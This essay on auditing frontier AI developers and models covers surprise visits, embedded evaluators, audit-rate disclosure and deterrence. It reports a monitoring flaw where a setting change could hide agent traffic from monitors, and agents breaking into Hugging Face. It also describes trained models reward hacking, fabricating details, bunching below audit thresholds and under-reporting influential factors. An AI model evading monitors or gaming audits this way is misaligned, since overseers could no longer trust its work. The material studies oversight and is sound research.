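Surprise is most useful for auditing deployed safeguards, because a developer can change a filter or a monitoring rule in minutes and change it back after the visit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that the evaluation group METR found in Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. Changing one setting could relabel an agent's traffic so that the monitors would probably miss it. A complete history of settings would reveal a temporary change. For public products, the auditor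 could also send test requests from ordinary accounts before and after the visit and compare the answers.

The developer can keep a copy of the released model and give the outside body its fingerprint at launch. The auditor can then test that copy months later, even if the developer has since changed the public version. The auditor would also have to check that customers received that same model, along with the instructions and filters the developer used at the time. Preserved copies don't solve the separate problem of models that recognise tests.

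If developers kept good records that could not be changed later, a regulator could give several weeks' notice for document reviews and model tests, and save unannounced checks for live safeguards and interviews. Developers would have to create these records for every release, including releases that no auditor will examine. A missing record would have to count as a violation in itself, or a developer could avoid the larger fine by keeping no records.

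### Surprise visits or a permanent presence

Auditors could also stay inside the company, so that their presence is routine. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published a case for this in September 2026. Charnock and colleagues call this an embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators get access to internal systems, staff and documents similar to that of employees doing comparable work. The evaluators usually work in the developer's offices.

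One argument for embedding evaluators in an AI company is that many risks now arise inside it, where AI agents write code and run experiments. Most outside evaluators test a finished model through an external connection shortly before launch. They can't see what permissions the agents have or who responds when a monitor raises an alarm, and they may never see a model that the company keeps for its own use. An embedded team could follow those internal models too, so a developer would gain less by shifting risky work from public releases to internal use.

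METR ran the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the agent-monitoring system and found previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues recommend going much further, with evaluators in place continuously and detailed public reports at least every quarter. The reports would cover the monitoring of internal agents, limits on what those agents can do, and whether models pursue the goals their developers intended (alignment). Serious concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. They cite precedents in other industries, including American nuclear plants, which each have at least two resident inspectors.

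Charnock and colleagues treat unannounced spot checks as an interim measure for companies that can't yet host a permanent team. They accept that surprise makes evaluators more likely to see normal conditions and could encourage good practice all year. But outsiders need vetting, secure devices and supervision before they can enter sensitive systems, and the company may have to pause or alter a large training run to accommodate them. Charnock and colleagues expect developers to be less willing to volunteer for such visits, and think surprise adds little where the evidence is hard to manipulate.

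A permanent team has weaknesses that a visiting team doesn't. Employees may watch what they say near the evaluators or move difficult conversations to channels the evaluators can't see. Evaluators who spend years with the same colleagues may become reluctant to criticise them. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating staff and having evaluators outside the company review the findings. In the hospital study, care improved while the surveyors were in the building, which offers some support for keeping evaluators on site, but a visit of a few days can't show whether staff would stay as careful with permanent observers.

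Unannounced random audits and embedded evaluators work better together. Embedded evaluators already have passes, laptops and security clearance, so they could pick a release at random in the morning and open its file an hour later. That removes most of the practical difficulty with surprise. The developer would know that evaluators were always present but not which release they would examine next. A regulator could occasionally send a different team to repeat one of their checks, in case the embedded evaluators had become too friendly with the company.

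### OpenAI's terms for four assessors

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators desks and access badges. According to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026), the evaluators could publish their main findings, including what access they had been refused, and the company would have no editorial control. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

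On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said the assessments also supported its commitments under the White House accord. The assessors have different assignments and get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and intermediate versions of models.

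| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets priorities within the agreed access; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
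| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

OpenAI controls most of the assessor's access. In many cases it approves each member of the assessor's team, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo may examine only agreed claims, models and periods. It also reports that Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has selected, though it can suggest others. OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

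None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That rule may well deter employees from reporting a skipped test. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

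The publication terms are better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's public account of the test. Apollo can now explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

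In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomes the four choices but points out that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessments are therefore unlikely to catch the violation in the launch example. OpenAI also knows everything the assessors will examine, so the assessments can't test the effect of surprise. Both sides intend to run a further Transluce study in early 2027, which is the closest link to release decisions because it would include information on how test results inform them.

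### Security, secrets and disruption

Developers may restrict access for security reasons as well as to hide bad news. An intruder who stole an evaluator's password might copy a model or remove its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues reply that on-site work can be safer than remote testing, because evaluators can use company devices in secure rooms and don't have to send credentials over the internet. OpenAI used this approach in a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research in July and August 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had escorts and that their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises.

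Audits could still come as a surprise with these precautions in place. Vetting an auditor takes time, but a regulator could vet a pool of them long before it randomly selects a release to audit. The developer would know who might come but not when, and it could keep a few secure laptops ready for them.

Trade secrets are harder to protect because evaluators may remember a useful training method after they hand back the laptop. Charnock and colleagues propose confidentiality agreements and a waiting period before an evaluator can work for a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners already have to wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. With strong enough limits, evaluators could pose less risk than the developer's own engineers, who may be able to join a rival directly. Waiting periods would make it harder to recruit evaluators, who are already scarce, so the audit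 fee may have to include compensation for them.

Audits also take up the time of engineers, lawyers and security staff. How much a surprise visit disrupts their work depends on what the auditor asks for. Opening a locked release file shouldn't interrupt a training run, but attacking a live monitoring system could set off false alarms and disrupt real work. An auditor could inspect the file at once and schedule the riskier tests for later, using preserved settings. An audit may save the company money if it finds a fault early. OpenAI said that the July incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

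Developers may also fear that an auditor's notes will end up in court. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that companies that volunteer for an assessment take on legal and reputational risks that those refusing one avoid. A compulsory scheme would remove that disadvantage. They also mention encouraging volunteers with exit clauses, which let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes. Such a clause would greatly weaken deterrence, because the developer could avoid reputational damage just when an audit had found something serious.

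## Knowing the audit rate: published, vague and secret sampling

Developers respond to what they believe the audit rate is. In the launch example, an audit rate of about 24% is enough to make skipping the hacking test unprofitable. A developer that thinks the rate is 10% will skip the test even if the regulator audits half of all releases, while one that thinks it is 40% will run the test even if the regulator audits nobody. An unknown rate can therefore deter more than a published one if developers overestimate it, or less if they underestimate it.

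A regulator can publish the audit rate, for example 25% of releases. It can also publish only a range, such as 10% to 40%, or say that it audits some releases but keep the rate secret. In all three cases, the developer doesn't know which release the auditor will pick.

### Reasons to publish the rate and reasons to hide it

Publishing the audit rate helps when developers underestimate it. If the regulator audits 25% of releases and a developer believes it audits 5%, the developer expects that by skipping the test it will gain $200 million and lose $42 million. Once it knows the true rate, its expected loss rises to $210 million, so it runs the test, and the regulator doesn't have to pay for another audit.

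A regulator could also cut a secret rate without anyone noticing, which is harder with a published one. Publication is also fairer, because a large developer that employs former evaluators may have a better idea of a secret rate than a new company without such contacts.

Secrecy helps the regulator when developers overestimate the audit rate. Suppose they all believe it is 30% and it is really 10%. The regulator then deters violations across 100 releases with ten audits, which cost $20 million. If it published the rate, it would need 24 audits, costing $48 million, for the same result. A developer that doesn't know the rate also can't work out exactly which violations are worth the risk.

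A published range falls between a published exact rate and a secret one, but vagueness by itself makes no difference to a developer that cares only about average profit. If the developer thinks every rate from 10% to 40% is equally likely, the average is 25%, and it expects to lose the same $210 million as under a published rate of 25%.

Many people, however, prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. A developer with this aversion would give extra weight to the 40% end of the range. If it acted on a weighted average of the two ends, it would comply once the 40% end had at least 46% of the weight. A confident start-up that gave that end only 30% of the weight would act as though the rate were 19%, and would skip the test.

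Laboratory evidence on uncertain audit rates is mixed. In a tax game that the economists Alm, Jackson and McKee published in 1992, uncertainty about the rules made players more compliant when they got nothing back for their taxes, but less compliant when the taxes paid for something they shared. AI developers may get something back for complying if audits also restrain their rivals, so a regulator can't assume that a vague audit rate will make them more careful.

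### Too few audits to go round

When a regulator has too few audits to reach the threshold across all releases, it may deter more violations by announcing which group of releases it will sample from. Ten audits spread over 100 releases give a rate of 10%, which deters no developer who knows it. If the regulator announces that all ten will fall within a named group of 40 releases, the rate in that group is 25% and all 40 comply. Developers of the other 60 can violate the rules without being audited. Ten audits could secure compliance in at most 42 releases, since 10 out of 42 only just reaches the threshold. If the regulator named the ten releases it would audit, only those ten would comply.

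Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) make the general argument in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* with an example of 100 citizens. Half would never commit a crime, and the other half will commit one unless they are certain to get caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone faces a 50% chance of being checked, and all 50 potential criminals offend. Now suppose 50 citizens have brown eyes and 50 have blue, with 25 potential criminals in each group. If the police check everyone with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes, only the 25 blue-eyed potential criminals offend. Eye colour is unrelated to crime in this example, so the crackdown works only because it is uneven.

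Some criminologists explain crackdowns as a bluff that leaves people overestimating the risk of being caught after enforcement falls. Lawrence Sherman recommended publicising crackdowns heavily, then reducing enforcement in secret, and warned that the bluff would stop working if overused. In the theory of Eeckhout and colleagues, crackdowns can work without fooling anyone. The police must tell people whether they are in the group facing the crackdown before they decide what to do, because a crackdown can't affect the decisions of people who don't know about it.

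Concentrating every audit on one group isn't always best when developers differ. Suppose skipping tests is worth $200 million on half of the 100 releases and $50 million on the other half, and the regulator can't tell which is which. A 6% audit rate deters the smaller violations, and a 24% rate deters both. Ten audits spread evenly would leave 50 violations, and ten concentrated on 40 releases would leave 60. The regulator could instead audit 22 releases at a rate of 24% and the other 78 at 6%. All of the 22 would comply, along with about half of the 78, leaving 39 violations. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the policy that minimises crime never needs more than two groups, however people's gains from crime are distributed.

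Researchers applied the theory to speed checks in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders between 2000 and 2003. Police planned the announced checks at least a month ahead and rotated them among roads fairly mechanically. The data cover 6.5 million cars and 206,146 tickets. By comparing drivers on announced roads with drivers elsewhere, the researchers estimated how much a higher chance of detection reduced speeding. They concluded that slightly more enforcement would cost about as much as the value of the lives it would save.

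The theory assumes that people can't easily move between groups, just as they can't change their eye colour, but AI developers often could. If the regulator announced heavier auditing of releases in March, a developer could launch in April. If it targeted flagship products, a developer could put the riskier features in a minor update. Selecting whole companies would prevent most of this switching, but it would burden some companies and leave their competitors free to rush.

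Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, considers how much an authority should disclose about what it will check. He compares school exams to the policing of speeding drivers. Students who find learning hard need to know exactly what the exam covers, or they may not study at all. More able students learn more under a vaguer standard, because they prepare for everything that might come up.

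The same reasoning applies to the contents of an AI audit. Suppose an auditor is certain to check a release that needs 20 safety tests, but has time to check for only five of them. If one of those five was skipped, the auditor finds out 70% of the time, and each skipped test it finds costs the developer $40 million. If the developer doesn't know which five the auditor will check, skipping any test carries an expected loss of $7 million. When each test costs $5 million to run, the developer runs all 20, and announcing the five would only lead it to skip the other 15. When each test costs $10 million, the developer runs none of them if the five are secret. Announcing the five raises the expected loss from skipping each of them to $28 million, so the developer runs those five.

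The economists Ederer, Holden and Meyer analyse deliberate opacity in a model of a worker who has two tasks and knows which is easier. If the employer publishes the pay formula, the worker can concentrate on the easier task. If the employer keeps the formula vague, a cautious worker hedges by doing some of each but bears more risk. Opacity is most useful when the employer needs both tasks done and extra effort on one can't make up for neglect of the other. This is often true of safety tests. Thorough testing for biological risks doesn't make up for an unfinished hacking test, so the auditor should be reluctant to reveal that it will look mainly at biology.

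| Work | What the authority could disclose | Disclosure does better when | Secrecy or uniform treatment does better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazear | Which conduct or material it will check | Compliance is costly compared with the threat | A spread-out threat is enough to secure compliance everywhere |
| Eeckhout and colleagues | Which group faces more checks | Checks are too few to deter everyone and people can't switch groups | The budget can deter everyone at a single rate |
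| Ederer, Holden and Meyer | How it weighs different tasks | One task can largely substitute for another | The authority needs effort on every task |

### What firms did when they learned the odds

These theories assume that people respond to the probability of a check. The most direct test with real businesses suggests that many respond mainly to the warning. In *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (2017), Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues worked with Uruguay's tax authority, which mailed letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms in August 2015. Some firms received a plain letter about the authority's work. Most of the others received a letter that also stated the chance of an audit within three years and the usual penalty for evasion.

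The researchers varied the stated chance of an audit without lying. For each firm, they calculated the audit rate in a random sample of 50 similar firms. Because the samples were small, the rate varied by luck, so two comparable firms might receive letters stating 8% and 15%. Across all the letters, the stated chance ranged from 2% to 25%.

Firms that read the audit statistics paid 6.3% more value-added tax over the following year than firms that received the plain letter. Since Uruguayan firms evaded an estimated 26% of this tax, evasion fell by roughly a quarter. But the size of the stated audit probability made almost no difference. Payments rose by 8.8% among firms told that their chance of an audit was 5% or less, and by 5.6% among those told that it was 19% or more. Firms also did not respond to the size of the stated penalty, which ranged from 15% to 68% of the unpaid tax.

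In a survey nine months later, firms that had received no information about audits put their chance of an audit at 40.7% on average, when the true figure was 11.7%. Firms that had read the statistics put it at 35.2%. The letters had apparently lowered the perceived audit rate and raised compliance at the same time, the opposite of what Becker's theory predicts. Bérgolo and colleagues suggest that the mention of an audit frightened owners, who then gave little thought to the odds.

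The evidence that the stated chance of an audit doesn't affect payments is less conclusive than the evidence that warnings do. The 90% confidence interval includes a rise in payments of nearly 10% when the stated chance goes from 2% to 25%. In a separate test, the authority told about 4,000 high-risk firms that it would audit either 25% or 50% of their group. Firms told 50% paid about 9% more than those told 25%, but the difference could be due to chance, and the same firms had paid about 9% less than the others before the letters went out.

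Bérgolo and colleagues also cite a laboratory tax game in which students complied more when the known audit rate was higher, though less than a calculating player would have. The experiments in Indonesia and Brazil found larger responses to higher audit rates, but in both, officials at higher risk of audit were also told of that risk. Some of the improvement in Olken's villages and in Brazilian procurement may therefore have come from the warning.

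A Danish experiment shows that audit warnings work only where an audit could find something the authority doesn't already know. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied more than 40,000 individual taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. The letters raised the income that people reported themselves but had no effect on income that employers and others had already reported to the authority. Outsiders hold few independent records of an AI developer's safety tests, so the threat of an audit could change what the developer reports about them.

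Large AI developers may still give more weight to the audit rate than Uruguayan shopkeepers did. The Uruguayan study excluded firms that had paid more than $100,000 in tax in the previous year, partly because a letter to a large company might not reach the people who make decisions. A developer with lawyers and financial analysts could easily calculate its expected loss from an audit rate. If it shared the Uruguayan firms' belief that the rate was 40.7%, it would expect a violation to cost $342 million and would comply. After reading that the true rate was 11.7%, it would expect to lose $98 million and would skip the test.

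The effect of warnings also fades. In Uruguay the effect in the second year was less than half the effect in the first and could have been due to chance. A regulator that relied on alarming letters would have to keep sending them, and developers that had received several without being audited might stop worrying.

### What a firm learns when no auditor comes

A developer can estimate a secret audit rate by counting its own audits. Suppose it starts with a Beta(3,7) belief about the rate, equivalent to having seen three audits in ten releases. Its best guess is 3/10, or 30%, so it runs its tests. Each unaudited release adds one to the denominator, so the estimate falls to 3/11, then 3/12, then 3/13. After three unaudited releases it is 23%, which is below the threshold, and the developer skips the next test.

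An audit of that fourth release would raise the estimate to 4/14, or 29%, and deter the developer again, but only until three more releases passed without an audit. A developer with more experience would change its estimate more slowly. If its belief were equivalent to having seen 30 audits in 100 releases, the estimate would fall below the threshold only after 27 unaudited releases in a row.

A secret audit rate can therefore fail to deter violations that the same rate would deter if published. If the true rate is 25%, a developer has a 42% chance of not being audited on any of its first three releases. In those cases, a developer with the weaker belief would start to violate, though it would have complied if the regulator had published the rate.

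Lukyanov (2026), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, shows that firms can draw a more damaging conclusion from silence, that the inspector is unable to audit. In his model, an inspector either lacks capacity and audits at a low fixed rate, or can raise its audit rate by trying harder, although some planned audits still don't happen. The firm doesn't know which kind of inspector it faces, but it sees whether each audit takes place.

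Suppose an AI regulator with working capacity audits 40% of releases and one without it audits 5%. A developer that sees an 80% chance that the regulator is capable expects an audit rate of 33%. Releases are more likely to go unaudited under the weak regulator, so after three unaudited releases in a row, the developer puts the chance of a capable one at about 50%. The expected audit rate is then 23%, too low to deter. This can happen even if the regulator is capable and doing all it can. Lukyanov calls this situation a capacity trap. Trying harder doesn't help until it produces an audit.

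One audit can undo much of the damage, even if it finds no violation. In the example, a clean audit after three missed ones would raise the developer's estimate of the probability that the regulator is capable to 89%, and the audit rate it expects to 36%. A regulator worried about its reputation should therefore announce its clean audits as well as the violations it finds, because an unannounced clean audit would look the same as no audit.

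A guaranteed minimum audit capacity also helps. Suppose the weak regulator could still audit 15% of releases and the capable one 37.5%, which gives the same initial expectation of 33%. The expected rate would then fall below the threshold after six missed audits instead of three. For AI, that could mean protecting the budget for a small permanent team before paying for occasional surges in auditing.

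The numerical example is simpler than Lukyanov's model, in which a firm also considers future profits and a detected violation ends its relationship with the inspector. A patient firm may need a very long silence before it is sure to violate. Lukyanov doesn't claim that every relationship ends in the trap, and his result holds only if a capable inspector, even a lazy one, audits more often than a weak one. In the model, a fixed audit rate that is the same for every kind of inspector avoids the trap, because a firm then can't learn anything about capacity from silence. A regulator could come close to this by publishing its audit rate and choosing whom to audit with a lottery that outsiders can verify.

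### More flags than reviewers can handle

Software could examine every release and pass suspicious ones to human auditors, so that no developer would go long without being checked. This helps only if people can review the releases it flags. Suppose a tool flags 70% of violations and, for every 100 releases, reviewers have time to check ten of the flagged ones, chosen at random. If the tool also flags 20% of compliant releases, there will be about 20 false alarms. A lone violator then has about a 34% chance of being flagged and reviewed, and with a fine of $1.2 billion, its expected loss is about $400 million. If the tool still flags 70% of violations but also flags half of all compliant releases, the expected loss falls to about $165 million and the violation becomes profitable.

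With the better tool, the same reviewers can sustain either full compliance or none, because violations lengthen the review queue. A developer complies if it expects everyone else to. But if all 100 releases involve violations, the tool flags 70 of them and reviewers get to only ten. Each violator then has only a 10% chance of getting caught and expects to lose $120 million, so none has a reason to stop.

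*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models firms that, once caught, can pay to redesign their conduct into a modified violation, which the regulator must then detect from scratch. For example, an AI developer whose auditor objected to a missing test might add one that is too easy to reveal anything. A modest investment in AI monitoring can therefore increase the regulator's workload without reducing harm, because the regulator keeps catching new versions of the same misconduct. Firms stop redesigning only when the investment exceeds a certain threshold, which rises if they can use AI to make redesign cheaper.

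Jin and colleagues conclude that when human review is scarce, a low rate of false alarms matters as much as catching more violations. A regulator of AI developers could limit how many flags the software raises and use the remaining staff for random audits. These audits would also show how many violations the software misses.

### A few developers who talk to each other

An audit rate would be particularly hard to keep secret among frontier developers. Suppose five companies make 20 releases a year between them, and each starts with the 30% belief described above. A company working alone would need about nine months to see three of its releases go unaudited. If staff at all five compared experiences, they could see three unaudited releases in under two months. If the true rate were 10% and two of the first year's 20 releases were audited, their shared estimate would fall to 5/30, or 17%. Published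 audit reports would let them make the same calculation without talking to each other.

If the audit rate is high enough, a regulator can benefit when companies share their experience of audits. At a true rate of 25%, five audits in the year would bring the companies' estimate to 8/30, or 27%, and news of each audit would reach developers that had not had one. But an unlucky run without audits could also mislead all five companies at once, so they might all cut corners in the same month.

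Publishing the rate also helps when each developer's decision depends on what it expects its rival to do. In the earlier example of a race, launching without the test was worth $200 million if the rival waited and $1 billion if the rival rushed. A developer that believes the audit rate is 30% expects a violation to cost it $252 million, so it will wait if it is sure that its rival will. But if the rate is secret, it doesn't know what its rival believes the rate to be. If it thinks there is more than a 6.5% chance that the rival believes the rate is low and will rush, it will rush too. A published rate of 30% would remove that doubt, because each company would know that the other had seen the same number.

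If a regulator has enough money, it would probably do best to publish a minimum audit rate above the threshold and keep the rest of its plans secret. It could promise to audit at least 25% of releases by public lottery, without revealing how many more it will audit because of tips or which tests it will examine. Any developer that believed the promise would expect a rate of at least 25%, so secrecy about the additional audits could only increase deterrence. With 20 releases a year, the minimum would cost around $10 million.

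A regulator that could afford only two audits would face a harder choice. It could announce a group of eight releases from which it would pick both, but with only five companies in the market, they would all soon know which competitors could take risks without being audited. Or it could keep the 10% rate secret and hope that developers overestimated it, which might work for a few months.

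## When the audited party is a model instead of a developer

AI agents now do some of the work behind a release, so an auditor may want to sample an agent's work as well as a company's decisions. Deterrence theory doesn't automatically apply to a model, which earns no revenue, pays no fines and may not remember its last audit. But researchers can run the same model thousands of times and change only the audit rate, which they couldn't do with a developer.

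### What a model could gain or lose

In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, a model writes several answers and a scoring program gives each one a number, called the reward. The training software then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The gain from a violation is the extra reward a bad answer earns when it isn't audited, and the sanction is the reward it loses when an audit finds the fault. The adjustments change the model's behaviour even if it has no information about the audit rate or the existence of audits. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" only to mean that a reward makes some behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

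Developers have usually stopped adjusting a model once it is in use. The threat of an audit can then work only through what the model believes, meaning the expectations it writes down or acts on. These come from its training and the text in front of it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes a design for long-running personal assistants that puts the threat into that text. Before each task, the software states the agent's pay, tenure and role, and periodic reviews promote or demote the agent. The software also picks the claims to check at random, because predictable audits are no better than none against an agent that games them. The design depends on agents responding to these terms, which needs to be tested experimentally.

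Restricting a model's access could serve as a sanction. *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026), a mathematical paper, considers an agent that gains g from breaking its instructions and loses L if its supervisor restricts it. In one of the paper's examples, each log or test result has a 40% chance of exposing a certain kind of violation, so a supervisor who waits for three results has a 78% chance of catching it. Waiting also delays the sanction. If the agent gives 10% less weight to each later period, waiting for three results deters best, and L must be at least 1.75 times g to deter the violation. With ten results, the supervisor is almost certain to catch the violation, but L must be 2.9 times g because the loss comes later.

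| | Developer | Model in training | Model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can lose | Money, time and reputation | Reward, which changes its later behaviour | Access or a passing score, if it responds to either |
| Memory between audits | Staff and records preserve it | The adjusted model keeps the effect without recalling any audit | Often none, unless the software supplies notes |
| Knowledge of the audit rate | From publication or experience | Not needed | Whatever its training and instructions lead it to expect |
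| Who answers for the result | The company, and perhaps its executives | The developer | The developer or the business that uses the model |

In every column of the table, people or companies are held responsible for the result. A developer can retrain or replace a model that fails an audit, and the model can't pay the $1.2 billion fine from the launch example. Auditing a model may therefore improve its work, but it gives managers a reason to delay an unsafe release only if they also lose something when the model fails an audit.

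### Frequent mild audits in training

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), Wang, Du and colleagues report the most direct experiment on audit rates in training. They trained small language models with rewards from a reward model, which estimates how good an answer is. These estimates are imperfect, and training tends to produce answers that score higher than they deserve. The researchers measured true quality with two stronger reward models and called the undeserved part of the score "rent", after the economists' term for income a firm gets by influencing a regulator instead of producing anything.

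Without audits, rent made up 41% to 66% of the improvement in the models' scores. The kind of rent depended on what the reward model scored too highly. Models trained with one reward model invented details about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97% to 100% of tests. Those trained with another left 67% or 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, depending on the model.

The researchers then added random audits to the training of one model. An audited answer received its true score instead of its ordinary one, minus a fine if its rent exceeded a set tolerance. They tried audit rates of 2%, 5% and 20%, with respective fines of 50, 20 and 5 per unit of excess rent, so that the audit rate times the fine was always 1. As the researchers apply Becker's theory, all three combinations should deter equally.

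Each trained model's score was its win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judges preferred its answers to those it gave before reinforcement learning. The judges were two AI models from a different family, and they compared each pair of answers in both orders.

| Audits in training | Fine per unit of excess rent | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.666 |
| Random, 2% | 50 | 0.672 |
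| Random, 5% | None | 0.680 |
| Random, 5% | 20 | About 0.708 |
| Random, 20% | 5 | 0.714 |
| Targeted, intended rate 5% | 20 | 0.731 |

Across the three rates of random auditing with fines, the win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.065). Rare audits with severe fines barely beat no audits. Most of the improvement came between audit rates of 2% and 5%, and raising the rate from 5% to 20% added less than 0.01. The results are therefore stronger evidence against very rare audits than for very frequent ones.

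Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how training works. Each training step used 512 answers. Early in training, about a tenth of answers exceeded the tolerance, so about one answer per step would be fined at a 2% audit rate and about ten at a 20% rate. The training software scores each answer by comparing its reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. The lowest score was −28.7 at the 2% rate, −7.5 at the 20% rate and −1.3 without audits. With rare audits, a few heavily fined answers dominated each adjustment to the model, which made training erratic.

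That explanation has no close equivalent in a company. A board that reads about a rival's $1.2 billion fine can consider its own company's risk of one, but training software only pushes the model away from the answers it penalizes. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how a regulator should divide its effort between auditing developers and fining them.

The expected loss also rose with the audit rate, even though the expected fine stayed the same. Suppose an answer has an ordinary score of 2 and a true score of 0.5, and the tolerance is 1. Its rent, the undeserved part of its score, is 1.5. That is 0.5 over the tolerance, so the expected fine is 0.5 at every audit rate. But an audit also takes away the rent, which adds 0.03 to the expected loss at a 2% rate and 0.30 at a 20% rate, for totals of 0.53 and 0.80.

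The researchers checked for this with a "back-tax" control, in which 5% of answers lost their undeserved score but were not fined. The control raised the win rate by 0.014, about a third of the improvement from 5% audits with fines. They conclude that deterrence caused most of the effect. But they ran the control only at 5%. Auditing at 20% replaces four times as many scores, so the extra accuracy could explain the small gain from 5% to 20%.

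The rare, severe audits reduced the violation they targeted, cutting the share of the score improvement that was rent from 0.41 to 0.20, but the judges liked the answers hardly any better. An auditor who counted only violations would have called this a success. A developer's release files could likewise become much cleaner without its releases becoming safer.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* also compares random audits with a rule that checked an answer whenever the reward model in use scored it much higher than a reward model from another family did. The two methods improved the win rate by about the same amount per audit. The rule was supposed to check 5% of answers but checked 8.2%, because the reward models disagreed more as training went on. Random audits don't have this problem because the auditor sets their rate directly.

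A fixed rule also has a threshold that a model can learn to exploit in training. Tax researchers look for bunching, an unusual number of people reporting incomes just below the point where a higher rate begins. Under the targeted rule, 3.7% more answers fell just below the audit threshold than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The difference was 3.6 percentage points (interval −0.2 to 7.6), so it may be due to chance. If the difference is real, the model learned to avoid the audits without being told the rule.

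The models in these experiments had 1 to 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than frontier models have. The audits used only one pairing of model and reward model, with three training runs for most conditions. Wang and colleagues make no claim about real regulators.

### An auditor that learns too

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the auditor followed fixed instructions. Agarwal and colleagues instead train two models together, a solver that answers problems and an auditor that selects which answers to challenge. As in the deterrence condition for developers, training pushes the solver towards good behaviour when the audit rate times the reward it loses if caught exceeds its extra gain from misbehaving. Larger penalties deter the solver at a lower audit rate, but they also reduce the auditor's incentive to challenge answers, as in the inspection game.

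Two people playing this game might settle on steady rates, but models in training may not, because each round of training changes them only slightly. Agarwal and colleagues therefore add a third program that keeps switching among several preset reward schemes. It measures each scheme's results on a batch of problems and favours the schemes that have worked best. They aim to keep the solver honest while the auditor rarely steps in.

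In tests on programming problems with Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, the method reduced hallucinations by up to 52% relative to the best alternatives tested. Hallucinations here are cases where the solver gives a confident wrong answer instead of declining. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the method reduced hallucinations by 32% relative to training with a fixed reward.

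When Agarwal and colleagues trained the solver (the audited model) alone, it learned to decline nearly every problem, like a developer that withholds safe models because it doesn't trust the auditor. In the simplest version of their game, the human supervisor values a correct answer at 1, declining at 0.1 and an undetected wrong answer at −1. The supervisor is therefore better off when the solver declines than when it bluffs, but a solver that always declines is of little use.

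The method relies on frequent feedback about whether answers were right. Software can test a program by running it, but a claim that a model is safe enough to release may take months to disprove. A regulator that audits 25 releases a year would also have far too few results to adjust its fines this way.

### Models that read the audit rule

In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) described the audit rule in the prompt, without training the models on audits, and asked the models to report which factors had influenced their answers. In one example, a manager must choose between two job candidates, and a model predicts who is more likely to get the job. It then scores how much each factor, such as the candidates' race or the need for punctuality, influenced its answer. An auditor can check a score by changing only that factor and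 seeing whether the answer changes.

Concentrating audits on the factors a model reports as important takes fewer tests than checking every factor, but it rewards under-reporting. Suppose changing one factor alters the answer half the time, and the auditor tests three changes. Even an honest report of 0.5 will differ from the measured result by chance, with an average penalty of about 0.083 per audit. A report of zero attracts no audit and therefore no penalty. If the auditor instead checks each factor 40% of the time regardless of the report, the average penalty is 0.033 for an honest report and 0.133 for a report of zero.

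A simulated agent that always chose the report with the highest reward set 36.9% of the influential factors to zero under the first rule. Under audits that ignored the report, it told the truth every time. Reserving a tenth of the audit budget for checks that didn't depend on the report was enough to make about 98% of its reports truthful. Adding a reward for every reported factor only led it to exaggerate the importance of irrelevant ones.

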